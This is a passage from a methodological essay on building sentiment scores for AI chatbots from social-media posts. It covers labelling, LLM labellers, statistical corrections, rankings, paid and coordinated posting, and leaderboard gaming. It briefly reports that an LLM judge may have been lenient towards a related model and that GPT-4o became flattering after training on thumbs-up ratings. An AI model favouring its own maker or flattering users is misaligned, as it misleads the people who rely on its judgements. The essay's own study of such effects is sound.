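People can disagree at each boundary between categories, so merging categories can raise agreement. When WS-DL reduced the six people's labels to negative or not negative, their kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.45, and with positive or not positive it rose to 0.48. The gain was much larger in *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of media coverage of a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. Two people labelled 153 items, and kappa rose from 0.37 with three categories to 0.78 with two. They had mostly disagreed about whether headlines on the response to the outbreak were neutral or positive.

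Areia, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis of Research Attention*, by contrast used seven levels, from strong negative to strong positive, for social-media posts about research, mainly on X. Their system, based on a language model and refined over three rounds of expert review, reached an F1 of 0.577, compared with 0.419 for an earlier system trained on 5,732 labelled examples. With several categories, researchers usually calculate F1 for each one and average the results. A high score is difficult on a seven-level scale because F1 counts "negative" in place of "strong negative" as an error. Rahimzadeh and colleagues got an F1 of 0.82 with three categories, but on different posts, taken from Reddit. Their human labellers had an alpha of 0.71.

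Using fewer categories also loses information. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), language models' sentiment scores correlated least with people's average ratings when the models used three-point scales (0.87 to 0.90, compared with up to 0.95 on other scales). A three-point scale can't distinguish mild from strong approval, but net sentiment ignores that difference, so three categories are enough for it.

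Another option is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each aspect, whether the author praises the model and whether the author criticises it. An author who does neither is neutral, and one who does both is mixed, which a three-way choice would mislabel. Merging positive and neutral into "not negative" might raise agreement further, but would make it impossible to calculate net sentiment.

### Building a reference set

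The labellers should first try the guide on perhaps 50 posts, discuss where they differed and rewrite the unclear rules. The reference set should then use new posts from the same sources as the score, because the labellers will have rewritten the rules with the trial posts in mind. At least two people should label each new post.

Annotators should work without seeing each other's labels or the program's. For *What Users Think of Generative AI*, two people labelled 300 reviews from the text alone, without the star ratings, and the first author settled their disagreements. An annotator who had seen a five-star rating might have overlooked a complaint in the text.

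Settling disagreements between labellers gives the program a single answer to match, but it also hides how hard the posts were to label. In the measles study, the two labellers had a kappa of only 0.48 on stance, and a third analyst settled all 67 disagreements by applying the written rules. A language model then reached a kappa of 0.89 with the settled labels. The model was evidently good at matching consistently applied rules, but two ordinary readers might not agree with it as often.

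Analysts should therefore keep the original votes so they can report accuracy separately for posts with strong, partial and very little agreement, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* does for other tasks. A labeller that fails on posts people also find confusing is much less worrying than one that misreads plain complaints. Some researchers drop the hardest cases instead. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of news coverage, leaves 10 of 250 articles out of one comparison because three people had each given them a different label.

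A reference set of 300 posts is large enough to estimate the labeller's overall accuracy. If the labeller gets 85% of them right, the margin of error is about four points. But if only 40 of the posts are about Quill 5, the margin for that model is about 11 points. An analyst who wants to compare models should draw a similar number of posts for each.

Human readers can also concentrate on difficult posts. *Me and My Bot* (2026) used three language models to code Reddit posts about AI companions, and the models agreed unanimously on about 60% of the codes. The human check of 125 posts oversampled those on which the models had differed. An analyst who does this has to reweight the results to match the proportions in the full set of posts. If, hypothetically, accuracy were 95% on unanimous posts and 60% on the rest, a sample split evenly between the two would show 77.5% accuracy. If 60% of all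 posts were unanimous, the true figure would be 81%.

### Language models as labellers

Language models can label far more posts than people can read, and they are accurate on plain text. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences, using four scales and three levels of prompt detail. They converted the ratings to a scale of 1 to 7 and compared them with ratings from ten people per sentence. On average, the ratings from a given combination of model, scale and prompt were only 0.07 points too high or too low. However, Grok 4.1 had written the sentences, and people agreed about them unusually well (alpha of 0.86), so real posts that are sarcastic or discuss several products at once will be harder to label.

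More detailed prompts made almost no difference to the sentiment ratings, but a few examples can still be necessary to make a model return labels at all. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B responded to 941 of 945 tweets with prose instead of a label when the prompt contained no examples. An instruction to choose neutral when unsure, like the one in *Beyond What Is Visible*, can cause an error that is harder to notice. If complaints are more often ironic than praise is, the model will label more of them neutral, and net sentiment will be too high. An analyst can check for this by running two versions of the prompt on the reference set.

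The choice of model had the largest effect on the sentiment ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that each model tended to rate either too high or too low, and that changing the model alone could shift the average by up to 0.39 points. Switching labelling models in the middle of a year could therefore make opinion appear to change when it hadn't. Before the developer retires the old model, the analyst should have both versions label the same posts.

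As with selection bias, collecting more posts doesn't remove these labelling errors. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023) compared human labels on 1,000 tweets with those of two older classifiers. Both classifiers labelled more tweets as positive and fewer as negative than people did, so a score based on either would have been too favourable to ChatGPT. An analyst can correct a score for such errors after measuring them on the reference set.

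Agreement between language models does not prove that they are right. In *Jawboning the Fed*, pairs of language models agreed on 82% to 84% of articles, while pairs of people agreed on 67% or 68%. But the models had identical instructions and probably overlapping training data, so they may have made the same mistakes. In the study of Arabic tweets, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model agreed on 91% of tweets, but these were mostly clear cases. Where the two models differed, Qwen matched the human labels only 18% of the time.

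### Whether a labeller favours its own maker

An analyst who ranks Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini will probably use one of them, or a closely related model, to label the posts. If a Claude model labelled complaints about Claude as milder than equivalent complaints about ChatGPT, the ranking would be biased in Claude's favour.

The evidence for this kind of favouritism is indirect. Researchers have found that language models acting as judges can prefer their own answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their ten models the correct answers to very hard questions and had them decide whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly. On 124 questions where nearly all the judges agreed, every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was to accept a wrong answer, while every mistake by three OpenAI models was to reject a right one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash might be favouring a related model.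 But all the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may be equally lenient with other models' answers, and grading an answer is a different task from reading somebody's opinion of a product.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) is closer to the problem in one way, because it tests whether language models rate comments differently depending on whom the comments are about. It found statistically significant differences. However, the ratings concerned things like insult and humiliation, and with thousands of comments even a tiny difference can be significant.

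An analyst can test for favouritism by swapping names. Suppose a labeller made by Larch Labs reads 400 posts twice, once with Larch as the model's name and once with Quill. The stance label changes in 20 posts, and in 15 of those the Larch version gets the more favourable label. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If each change is a single step, such as from "against" to "neutral", the name Larch raises net sentiment by (15 − 5) ÷ 400, or 2.5 points. The analyst should leave out posts about a feature that only one product has, because the swap would make them false.

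Masking can prevent the problem. A program replaces model and developer names with "Model A" and "Developer A" before the labeller reads the post, and keeps a list for matching the labels to the right models afterwards. Some clues will remain, such as the name of a feature or the price of a plan. Masking can also remove information the labeller needs. For example, a labeller can recognise "about as reliable as Larch 1" as an insult only if they see the name and know that Larch 1 kept crashing. It is therefore worth comparing masked and unmasked labels on the reference set before deciding whether to mask.

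Using labellers from several makers limits the influence of any one of them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three models reduced the average deviation on sentiment by 37%. People can then read the posts the labellers disagree on, plus a sample of the others in case the labellers all make the same mistake.

Errors also need checking separately for each model, because high overall accuracy can hide different error rates. In an invented reference set, Larch 2 and Quill 5 each have 50 favourable and 50 critical posts. The labeller reads all the praise correctly, but mistakes 10% of the criticism of Larch 2 and 20% of the criticism of Quill 5 for praise. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%, but it gives Larch 2 a net sentiment of +10 and Quill 5 a net sentiment of +20, when both should be 0. This can happen without any bias towards Quill 5, for instance if its users are more sarcastic.

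## Turning labelled posts into a score

When the labellers finish, the analyst has a table with one row per post. In this invented example, five people wrote 20 first-hand reports about Larch 2 in one week. Each author's score is their net sentiment.

| Author | Positive posts | Negative posts | Author's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0 | +100 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | +100 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
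| Dev | 1 | 0 | +100 |
| Esme | 0 | 14 | −100 |

Counting posts gives 5 positive and 15 negative, for a net sentiment of −50. Averaging the five authors' scores gives +40. Without Esme, the figures would be +67 and +75, so she lowers the post count score by 117 points and the author average by 35.

The score should describe what users think, so each user should count once, however often they post. *Mapping Language Literacy At Scale* (2023) does this for Facebook posts by calculating a rate for each user and then averaging over users. Rahimzadeh and colleagues count posts instead, though they acknowledge that the same people post repeatedly. The difference can matter a good deal in a campaign like #keep4o, where accounts averaged nearly four posts each.

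Averaging Chloe's posts gives her a neutral score, but she may have changed her mind on Thursday. An analyst who wants to measure opinion at the end of the week could instead use each author's latest post, as long as the rule stays the same from week to week. Esme's 14 posts are still worth reading because they may describe in detail a fault that others mention once.

### Choosing what to report

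The simplest score is the share of posts that are positive, but it doesn't distinguish neutral posts from negative ones. In Rahimzadeh and colleagues' data, the trend in the positive share for OpenAI's models fell by only about one percentage point between late 2022 and late 2025. Over the same period, the negative share rose by about 19 points, almost entirely because the neutral share shrank. Net sentiment, which is the positive share minus the negative share, therefore fell by about 20 points.

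Net sentiment can also hide a drop in neutral posts, because rises in the positive and negative shares partly cancel out. After xAI released Grok 3, the positive share rose by 4.2 points and the negative share by 8.0, so net sentiment fell by only 3.8 points while the neutral share fell by 12. The rise in the positive share could be chance, since only 331 posts came from before the launch. It is best to publish the positive and negative shares beside the net figure.

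Scoring each aspect separately shows why an overall score changed. Suppose 300 authors judge Larch 2's ability, with a net sentiment of +40, and 100 others judge its price and limits, with a net sentiment of −60. The overall score is +15. The next month, Larch Labs tightens the limits, and 300 authors judge price and limits instead of 100. If both aspect scores stay the same, the overall score drops to −10. The drop reflects a real grievance, but someone who saw only the overall score might conclude that the model had become less capable.

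### Likes and views

Counting each author equally measures authors' satisfaction better than weighting posts by views. Suppose 99 satisfied authors get 1,000 views each, and one dissatisfied author gets a million. Net sentiment is +98 when each author counts equally and −82 when each view does. The second figure describes what readers saw, which may be useful to Larch Labs' publicity department.

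Weighting by popularity can also push scores in a consistent direction. In Dubach's Hacker News sample, negative posts averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts, so weighting by points would raise the negative share from about 65% to about 83% (0.65 × 35.6 ÷ 28). A like is also not a first-hand report, because the person who clicked may never have used the model and may just have found the post funny.

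The labeller may also make more mistakes on widely seen posts, perhaps because those posts are more sarcastic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that in that case, ordinary error rates give the wrong correction for a score weighted by exposure.

### Weighting towards the model's users

Some weighting is useful. If a group is scarcer among the authors than among the model's users, the analyst can make each of its members count for more:

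**weight = group's share of all users ÷ group's share of the sampled authors**

In the earlier invented example, developers are 5% of Larch 2's users but 80% of the sample, so only 46% of the sample is satisfied. Each ordinary user gets a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, and each developer gets 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 0.0625. Weighting gives the correct share of satisfied users, 68.5%.

The weights make the estimate less precise, because it depends mostly on a few people. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of unweighted authors is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 authors in this example, that gives about 221.

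An analyst can usually see an author's language, forum and posting frequency, and sometimes their job or subscription plan, but rarely their age, income or education. The analyst also needs to know how common each group is among the model's users, which normally requires a survey or figures from the developer.

Weighting users by guesses at their missing traits can make predictions less accurate. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, estimated the age, gender, income and education of 6 million Twitter users from their language. They weighted the users to match the census in each of 2,041 American counties, then used the weighted language to predict each county's health and life satisfaction. Without weights, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.64 with the real figures. All six standard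 ways of weighting on several traits at once lowered the correlation, to between 0.47 and 0.63.

Giorgi and colleagues blame estimates that bunched too closely around the average and groups with so few members in the sample that their weights became extreme. After they spread out the estimates to match survey data and merged small neighbouring groups, weighting by income raised the correlation to 0.67. Both problems would also arise in measuring opinion of a chatbot, although that is a different task from predicting a county's health. A few broad groups, based on traits that people state about themselves, are probably safer than many narrow ones.

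Even if the analyst knows these traits perfectly, weighting on them doesn't correct for differences within each group. Suppose dissatisfied ordinary users of Larch 2 are twice as likely to post as satisfied ones. Then only 54% of the ordinary users in the sample will be satisfied, compared with the true 70%. The weighted score will be about 53%, which is closer to the truth than the unweighted 43% but still 15 points too low. The analyst can't fix this by weighting on satisfaction, because the share of satisfied users is unknown.

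### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

A labeller's mistakes don't necessarily cancel out, but the analyst can correct for them using error rates from the reference set. For negative reports, sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly negative reports that the labeller marks as negative. Specificity is the share of all other reports that the labeller does not mark as negative.

The observed negative share has two parts: negative reports that the labeller caught, and other reports that it marked by mistake.

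**observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The correction can reverse a ranking, as in this invented comparison.

| | Observed negative | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected negative |
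|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 ÷ 0.65 = 38.5% |
| Model B | 32% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.22 ÷ 0.80 = 27.5% |

Model A seems to attract slightly fewer complaints, but only because the labeller misses three in ten of them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar problem with real data. Two language models judged whether Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw judgements put it 12 or 13 points behind, depending on the judge. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. The judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. It is therefore worth estimating error rates separately for each model, even though people must label twice as many posts.

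The error rates are estimates too, and they make the corrected share less certain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance, to which they add small-sample adjustments:

**variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] ÷ (sens + spec − 1)²**

Here p is the observed share among n reports, t is the corrected share, and the reference set contains m₁ negative reports and m₀ others. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Suppose Models A and B each have 2,000 reports from different authors, and each has its own reference set of 100 negative reports and 200 others. Correction widens the margins from about 2 points to 6.8 for A and 5.0 for B. The corrected gap between the models is 11 points, with a margin of 8.4, so the reversal is outside the margin of error, but not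 by much.

To correct net sentiment, the analyst can correct the positive and negative shares separately and then subtract the negative from the positive. We can do this roughly with Rahimzadeh and colleagues' figures. Their labeller marked 38% of posts as negative and 20% as positive. On the reference set, its sensitivity and specificity were 0.95 and 0.90 for negative posts, and 0.85 and 0.90 for positive ones. The corrected shares are about 33% and 14%, so net sentiment only moves from −18 to −19, but more than half of the posts are now estimated to be neutral. These corrections may be too large, especially for positive posts. The reference set drew equally on posts that an earlier labeller had called positive, neutral and negative, so it probably over-represents neutral posts that look like praise.

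The reference set must also use the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic checks on AI agents that handle transactions, warns against combining error rates for one unit with an observed share for another. If the score averages over authors, the analyst should build the reference set by drawing authors at random and then drawing one post from each.

Sometimes the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible. With Model A's error rates, an observed share of 3% becomes −3%, because the labeller would be expected to mark 5% of reports by mistake even if nobody had complained. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected shares for one film catalogue fell below zero because the specificity was estimated from only three labels. A negative share can be reported as zero, but labelling more posts by hand is a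 better remedy.

### Prediction-powered inference

The analyst could ignore the automatic labels and use the negative share from the reference set, which people have already labelled. This is often a good choice. Lee and colleagues' results imply that, for a labeller with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85% before the error-rate formula can beat a count of the same number of hand labels. That threshold applies when half of the reports are negative, which is the most favourable case for the formula.

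Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources in a different way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a general method for using machine predictions without assuming anything about how the machine makes them. For a share, it starts with the hand labels and adjusts for how typical the reference set appears to be:

**estimate = human share in reference set + λ × (automatic share in all reports − automatic share in reference set)**

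In a hypothetical example, people mark 28% of 300 reference reports as negative, and the labeller marks 33% of the same reports as negative. Across all 20,000 reports, the labeller marks 32% as negative, so the reference set seems to contain slightly too many negative reports. In the original method, λ is 1, and the estimate is 28 + (32 − 33) = 27%.

*PPI++* (2023) sets λ, the weight on the automatic labels, according to the labeller's quality. If the labeller is useless, λ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the hand labels. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, λ in this example is about 0.7 and the estimate is 27.3%. The margin of error is about 3.3 points, compared with about 5.1 from the 300 hand labels alone. The method works for averages on a rating scale as well as for shares.

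In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals. They kept a random tenth of the human votes as a reference set and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the rest. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate formula and 27 to 30 with the tuned method. But 40 to 50 human votes alone would give an interval roughly 25 points wide, so these labellers, which predicted votes poorly, did not make the estimate more precise.

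Prediction-powered inference requires a reference set that is a random sample of the reports the score covers, so an old reference set can bias the score. Suppose 20% of reports were negative when people labelled the reference set. A labeller with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would have marked 26% as negative, 6 points too many. If 50% of reports are negative after a bad launch, the labeller marks 50%, but the original method would still subtract 6 points and give 44%. The error-rate formula would give 50% if the labeller's error rates hadn't changed, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend it. However, new complaints may be harder to label than old ones, which would change those rates. It is best to hand-label a fresh random sample in each period and use the tuned method, and to use the error-rate formula only when nobody has time to label a new sample.

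### Authors who have used both models

Two models can get different scores because different people use them. Even the same models can score differently depending on where people post about them. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative in forums devoted to Claude, and 28.7% elsewhere. Net sentiment was about −12 in the Claude forums and −2 elsewhere.

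An author who has used both models provides a fairer comparison. Someone who complains about everything will rate both Larch 2 and Quill 5 poorly, but can still say which did the job better. The author's temperament, profession and standards affect both ratings, so neither model scores lower just because its users are harsher. The analyst should keep posts that name several models. Rahimzadeh and colleagues excluded posts naming more than one provider from their launch analysis to make it clear which model each opinion was about, but this also removed these comparisons.

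The Bradley–Terry model turns such preferences into a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe the version behind Chatbot Arena. Each model has a score, and only the difference between two scores matters:

**probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))**

Suppose 60 of 90 authors who have used both prefer Quill 5 to Larch 2. The odds are 2 to 1, so Quill's score is higher by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Another 100 authors have used Larch 2 and a third invented model, Fern 3, and 75 of them prefer Larch. The odds are 3 to 1, so Larch's score is about 1.10 higher than Fern's. Adding the differences puts Quill 1.79 above Fern, which means odds of 6 to 1, or an 86% chance that an author would prefer Quill, even if nobody has compared those two directly. With more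 models, no set of scores will match all the preferences exactly, so a program finds the scores that make the preferences most likely. Chatbot Arena handles ties by counting each win as two wins, and each tie as one win and one loss.

The prediction about Quill and Fern assumes that the two groups of authors want similar things. If programmers compared Quill with Larch and novelists compared Larch with Fern, differences between audiences would again affect the ranking. Any direct preferences between Quill and Fern are a useful check on the ranking.

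People who switch models are also more likely to post than people who try a rival and stay put. Someone who posts "Moved our invoices from Larch 2 to Quill 5" might not have bothered to post "tried Quill 5, still using Larch 2". A newly released model could therefore win too many comparisons. Even without this bias, a few votes can decide a close ranking. Huang and colleagues could change the top model on Chatbot Arena by removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of the votes.

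### A margin of error from resampled authors

If 400 authors write ten posts each and never change their minds, the 4,000 posts contain only 400 opinions. Treating the posts as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points on an evenly split share, when the correct margin is about 4.9. Real authors are less consistent, and some write far more than others, so no simple formula covers every case. A method called the bootstrap covers them all by recalculating the score on many altered copies of the data.

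1. Draw authors at random from the sample until there are as many as before. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Include all the posts of each author drawn, as many times as the author appears.
3. Redraw the reference set in the same way and recalculate the labeller's error rates.
4. Recalculate the score, including any weights and corrections.

After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses nearly the same method, with scientific papers in place of authors. For a Bradley–Terry ranking, the last step is to recalculate all the models' scores.

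Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, tested the effect of resampling single observations instead. They repeatedly split Facebook users at random into two groups that had received the same treatment, so any difference was due to chance. A 95% interval should detect a false difference about 5% of the time. In two weeks of data on search clicks, the false-positive rate was nearly 50% when they resampled single observations and near 5% when they resampled users.

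Replies in the same thread can also resemble one another, because people respond to the same screenshot or join the same argument. *Social Influence in Social Advertising* (2012) dealt with a similar problem by giving every user and every advert a random weight in each repetition and multiplying the two. An analyst can do the same with authors and threads, though the resulting interval will be somewhat wider than necessary.

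An interval computed by resampling leaves out selection bias, because every resample contains only people who posted. Meng's identity implies that this bias can be several times larger than the stated margin. Alongside the interval, the analyst should report the wider range produced by varying the assumed posting rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, and state those rates.

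## Paid promotion, coordinated posting and platform influence

Every correction and margin of error so far assumes that posts come from real people describing their own experience. A developer, a rival or a determined group of fans can deliberately violate that assumption with a small number of accounts.

In a hypothetical week, 2,000 authors post about Larch 2, half positively and half negatively. If 100 coordinated accounts then post one favourable report each, the positive share rises from 50% to 52.4% (1,100 of 2,100), and net sentiment rises from 0 to +4.8 points. Many real gaps between models are smaller than that. For example, only 3.9 net points separated DeepSeek, Claude and ChatGPT among current users in YouGov's American survey.

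If the same 100 accounts also complain about Quill 5, which has 2,000 evenly divided authors of its own, Quill's positive share falls to 47.6%. That is 4.8 points below Larch 2's share, even though people like the two models equally. On a forum with 200 authors, ten accounts would produce the same gap. Counting posts instead of authors increases the effect. If each genuine author posts once and each coordinated account posts ten times, Larch 2's positive share rises to 67%.

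### Who has a reason to distort the score

| Source | Motive | Signs in the data | Innocent posts with the same signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid creators | Fees, gifts, bonuses | Shared phrases, tracking links, posts bunched around campaign dates | Fans repeating a launch slogan |
| Employees and investors | Salary, shares | Praise within minutes of a launch, hardly any complaints | Testers with early access |
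| Organised fans or critics | Loyalty, anger | One hashtag, many posts per account | Complaints about a real fault that hit everyone on the same day |
| Fake or automated accounts | The operator's fee or cause | Near-identical wording, doubtful locations, many replies to the same few people | Scheduled posts, people using a VPN |
| AI-written posts | Cheap volume | Fluent praise with no task, or a suspiciously tidy one | People who had a model translate or polish their own opinion |

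Genuine posts can show the same signs as paid or coordinated ones, so no single sign should disqualify a post. The #keep4o campaign, for example, was organised, but many of its members had lost a model they used every day.

Even without a sponsor, people can earn money from exaggerated stories about chatbots, because X shares revenue with some creators. 404 Media (2026) reported that X suspends creators from the scheme for 90 days if they post AI-made war footage without labelling it, but this rule doesn't cover invented chatbot disasters.

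### Documented campaigns

OpenAI pays creators openly. According to 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026), Instagram posts with a ChatGPT partner hashtag rose from 61 in June 2026 to 141 in August. An analyst can easily remove these posts. Gifts are harder to handle. *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a 'comms disaster' instead* (Sataua, 2026) describes a luxury retreat for creators in New York's Hudson Valley, which drew an online backlash. A guest who praises ChatGPT a month later may be sincere, but the analyst should decide beforehand how long to exclude such guests from the main score. *ChatGPT US Online Discourse Initial Deep Dive* (2026) recommends measuring what creators distribute separately from what users experience.

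Some smaller AI companies have been less open. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Higgsfield, which sells video-generation tools, offered creators between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per post, and that thousands of promotional videos followed. At $300 a post, the 100 favourable reports about Larch 2 would cost $30,000. Indicator found a campaign for Jenni, an AI study app, that recruited young creators with cash bonuses for viral posts. More than a third of the creators' profiles didn't mention Jenni, and none of the videos that Indicator reviewed disclosed the payment in their audio or visuals.

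Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. This is evidence that the groups have the motive and money to pay for posts about models, but it does not show that they have done so.

Paid posts about AI companies are better documented. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* examined shortened links that more than 80 influencers had shared on X. The links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators per click or action. Many of the promoted articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended Nvidia's chip sales to China. Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor. One was labeled as an ad and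 named Build American AI, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry.

Many of the links lead to pages whose URLs include Urban Legend's name as the traffic source, which is strong evidence that it was involved. The evidence that it paid for any particular post is indirect, and it is uncertain who most of the clients were. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, also campaigns on AI and takes a side in these disputes.

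A week earlier, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* had described a network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They posed as people such as day traders, a nurse's aide and a data scientist. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times, mostly in support of Nvidia's position on chip exports, and some had attacked Anthropic for its views on safety. Six of them defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in almost the same words. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American, but nearly all of those carried a warning that the location might be wrong. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and had not managed to identify who was behind them.

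None of these cases shows a leading developer secretly paying people to praise its chatbot. Most of the political posts are about companies and policy, so the labelling guide's question about first-hand use would exclude them. But someone who can run an account as a fictional nurse's aide can also use it to post a false first-hand report, such as a claim that Claude ruined her shift notes, and that post could pass the same question.

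Estimates of how many accounts on X are automated can't be used to work out how many are in a particular sample, because fake accounts gather around the subjects their operators care about. In 2022, Twitter estimated that false and spam accounts made up under 5% of its daily users, which Elon Musk disputed while trying to get out of buying the company. X had 125 million daily mobile users in January 2026, according to figures cited by Fischer and Mills, so 400 fake accounts would be about three for every million users. If all 400 joined a discussion with 2,000 genuine authors, they would be one in six of the participants.

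### When the platform's owner sells a model

xAI, which makes Grok, acquired X in 2025. As Fischer and Mills report, it planned to combine the two companies' data, models, computing power and distribution. It therefore has a reason to help posts that praise Grok, and control of the system that decides who sees them.

It is unclear whether X does so. X has published a description of its ranking system, but outsiders can't use it to confirm how the live system treats every account. In February 2023, Platformer reported that engineers had boosted Musk's own posts by a factor of 1,000. That report concerns one account, months before Grok existed, so it doesn't show that X now promotes Grok's admirers or hides Claude's. xAI's win in the poll on trust doesn't show whether X does this either.

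An analyst could look for favouritism by comparing how many views the same people's posts about different models get. Suppose 200 panel members have praised both Grok and Claude, and their posts about Grok typically get 3,000 views while those about Claude get 2,000. Readers on X may be more interested in Grok. The difference would be more suspicious if it appeared suddenly, with no launch or news to explain it, and affected every kind of post about Grok.

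Giving every author equal weight, however many views their posts get, keeps the ranking system from changing the score directly. The ranking system can still affect the score indirectly, because people who get no response may stop posting. Morabito and colleagues also found that what people read about a model affects their opinion after they try it. Suspensions change the sample too. Higgsfield's X account, with almost 200,000 followers, disappeared in February 2026. PiunikaWeb suggested that the volume of promotion had caught X's attention, but X gave no reason. Comparing results with Reddit is a useful check. If Grok leads on X and trails everywhere else, the analyst should report both results and not average them.

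Like X's owner, OpenAI is an AI developer with a media business. It acquired TBPN, a live technology show with an audience of AI insiders on X, for a rumoured "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Posts by TBPN's hosts now belong with those by OpenAI's employees, which are excluded from the main score.

### What happens when developers aim at the score

Once customers or journalists rely on a sentiment score, developers have a reason to raise it, including in ways that may not improve the model. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

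Developers have already influenced published scores on blind-vote leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the chosen version's score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Since every score contains some luck, the highest of several will on average be too high, even if the versions are equally good.

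To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. Arena also objected to a simulation in which ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. Elsewhere, the paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in.

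Both sides are partly right, as a rough calculation shows. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. The highest of 27 random draws is, on average, about two standard errors above the mean, so a developer who tested 27 equally good versions with that precision would gain about 20 points by luck. Once the released version had received as many new votes as it did in testing, about 10 of those points would remain. Luck therefore matters most in the first days after release, when a launch gets the most attention.

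The larger disagreement is about score gains that aren't due to luck. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that testing does this. But the model that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain among human voters. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on it.

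The researchers wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit private versions to, for example, three at a time. Arena promised only to mark retired models, to state openly that any developer may test several versions, and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after release. It kept its policy of publishing results only for models that the public can use.

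A developer can also target a sentiment score without faking any posts. Larch Labs could give five versions of its model to friendly creators and release the one that drew the most enthusiastic posts. It could raise usage limits for the two weeks after a launch, when analysts are watching, and lower them later. It could invite users to post about the model only after a task has gone well. The resulting posts would all be honest first-hand reports, so a filter for fake accounts would not remove them. Training a model to please posters could also bring back the flattery that OpenAI encouraged in GPT-4o when it trained on thumbs-up ratings.

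### Defences and what they cost

Checking for disclosures takes little work. The analyst removes posts that have #ad, partner hashtags, discount codes or X's "Paid Partnership" label. Creators attach that label themselves. X was the last major platform to offer one, according to eMarketer's *X adds paid partnership labels for creators*.

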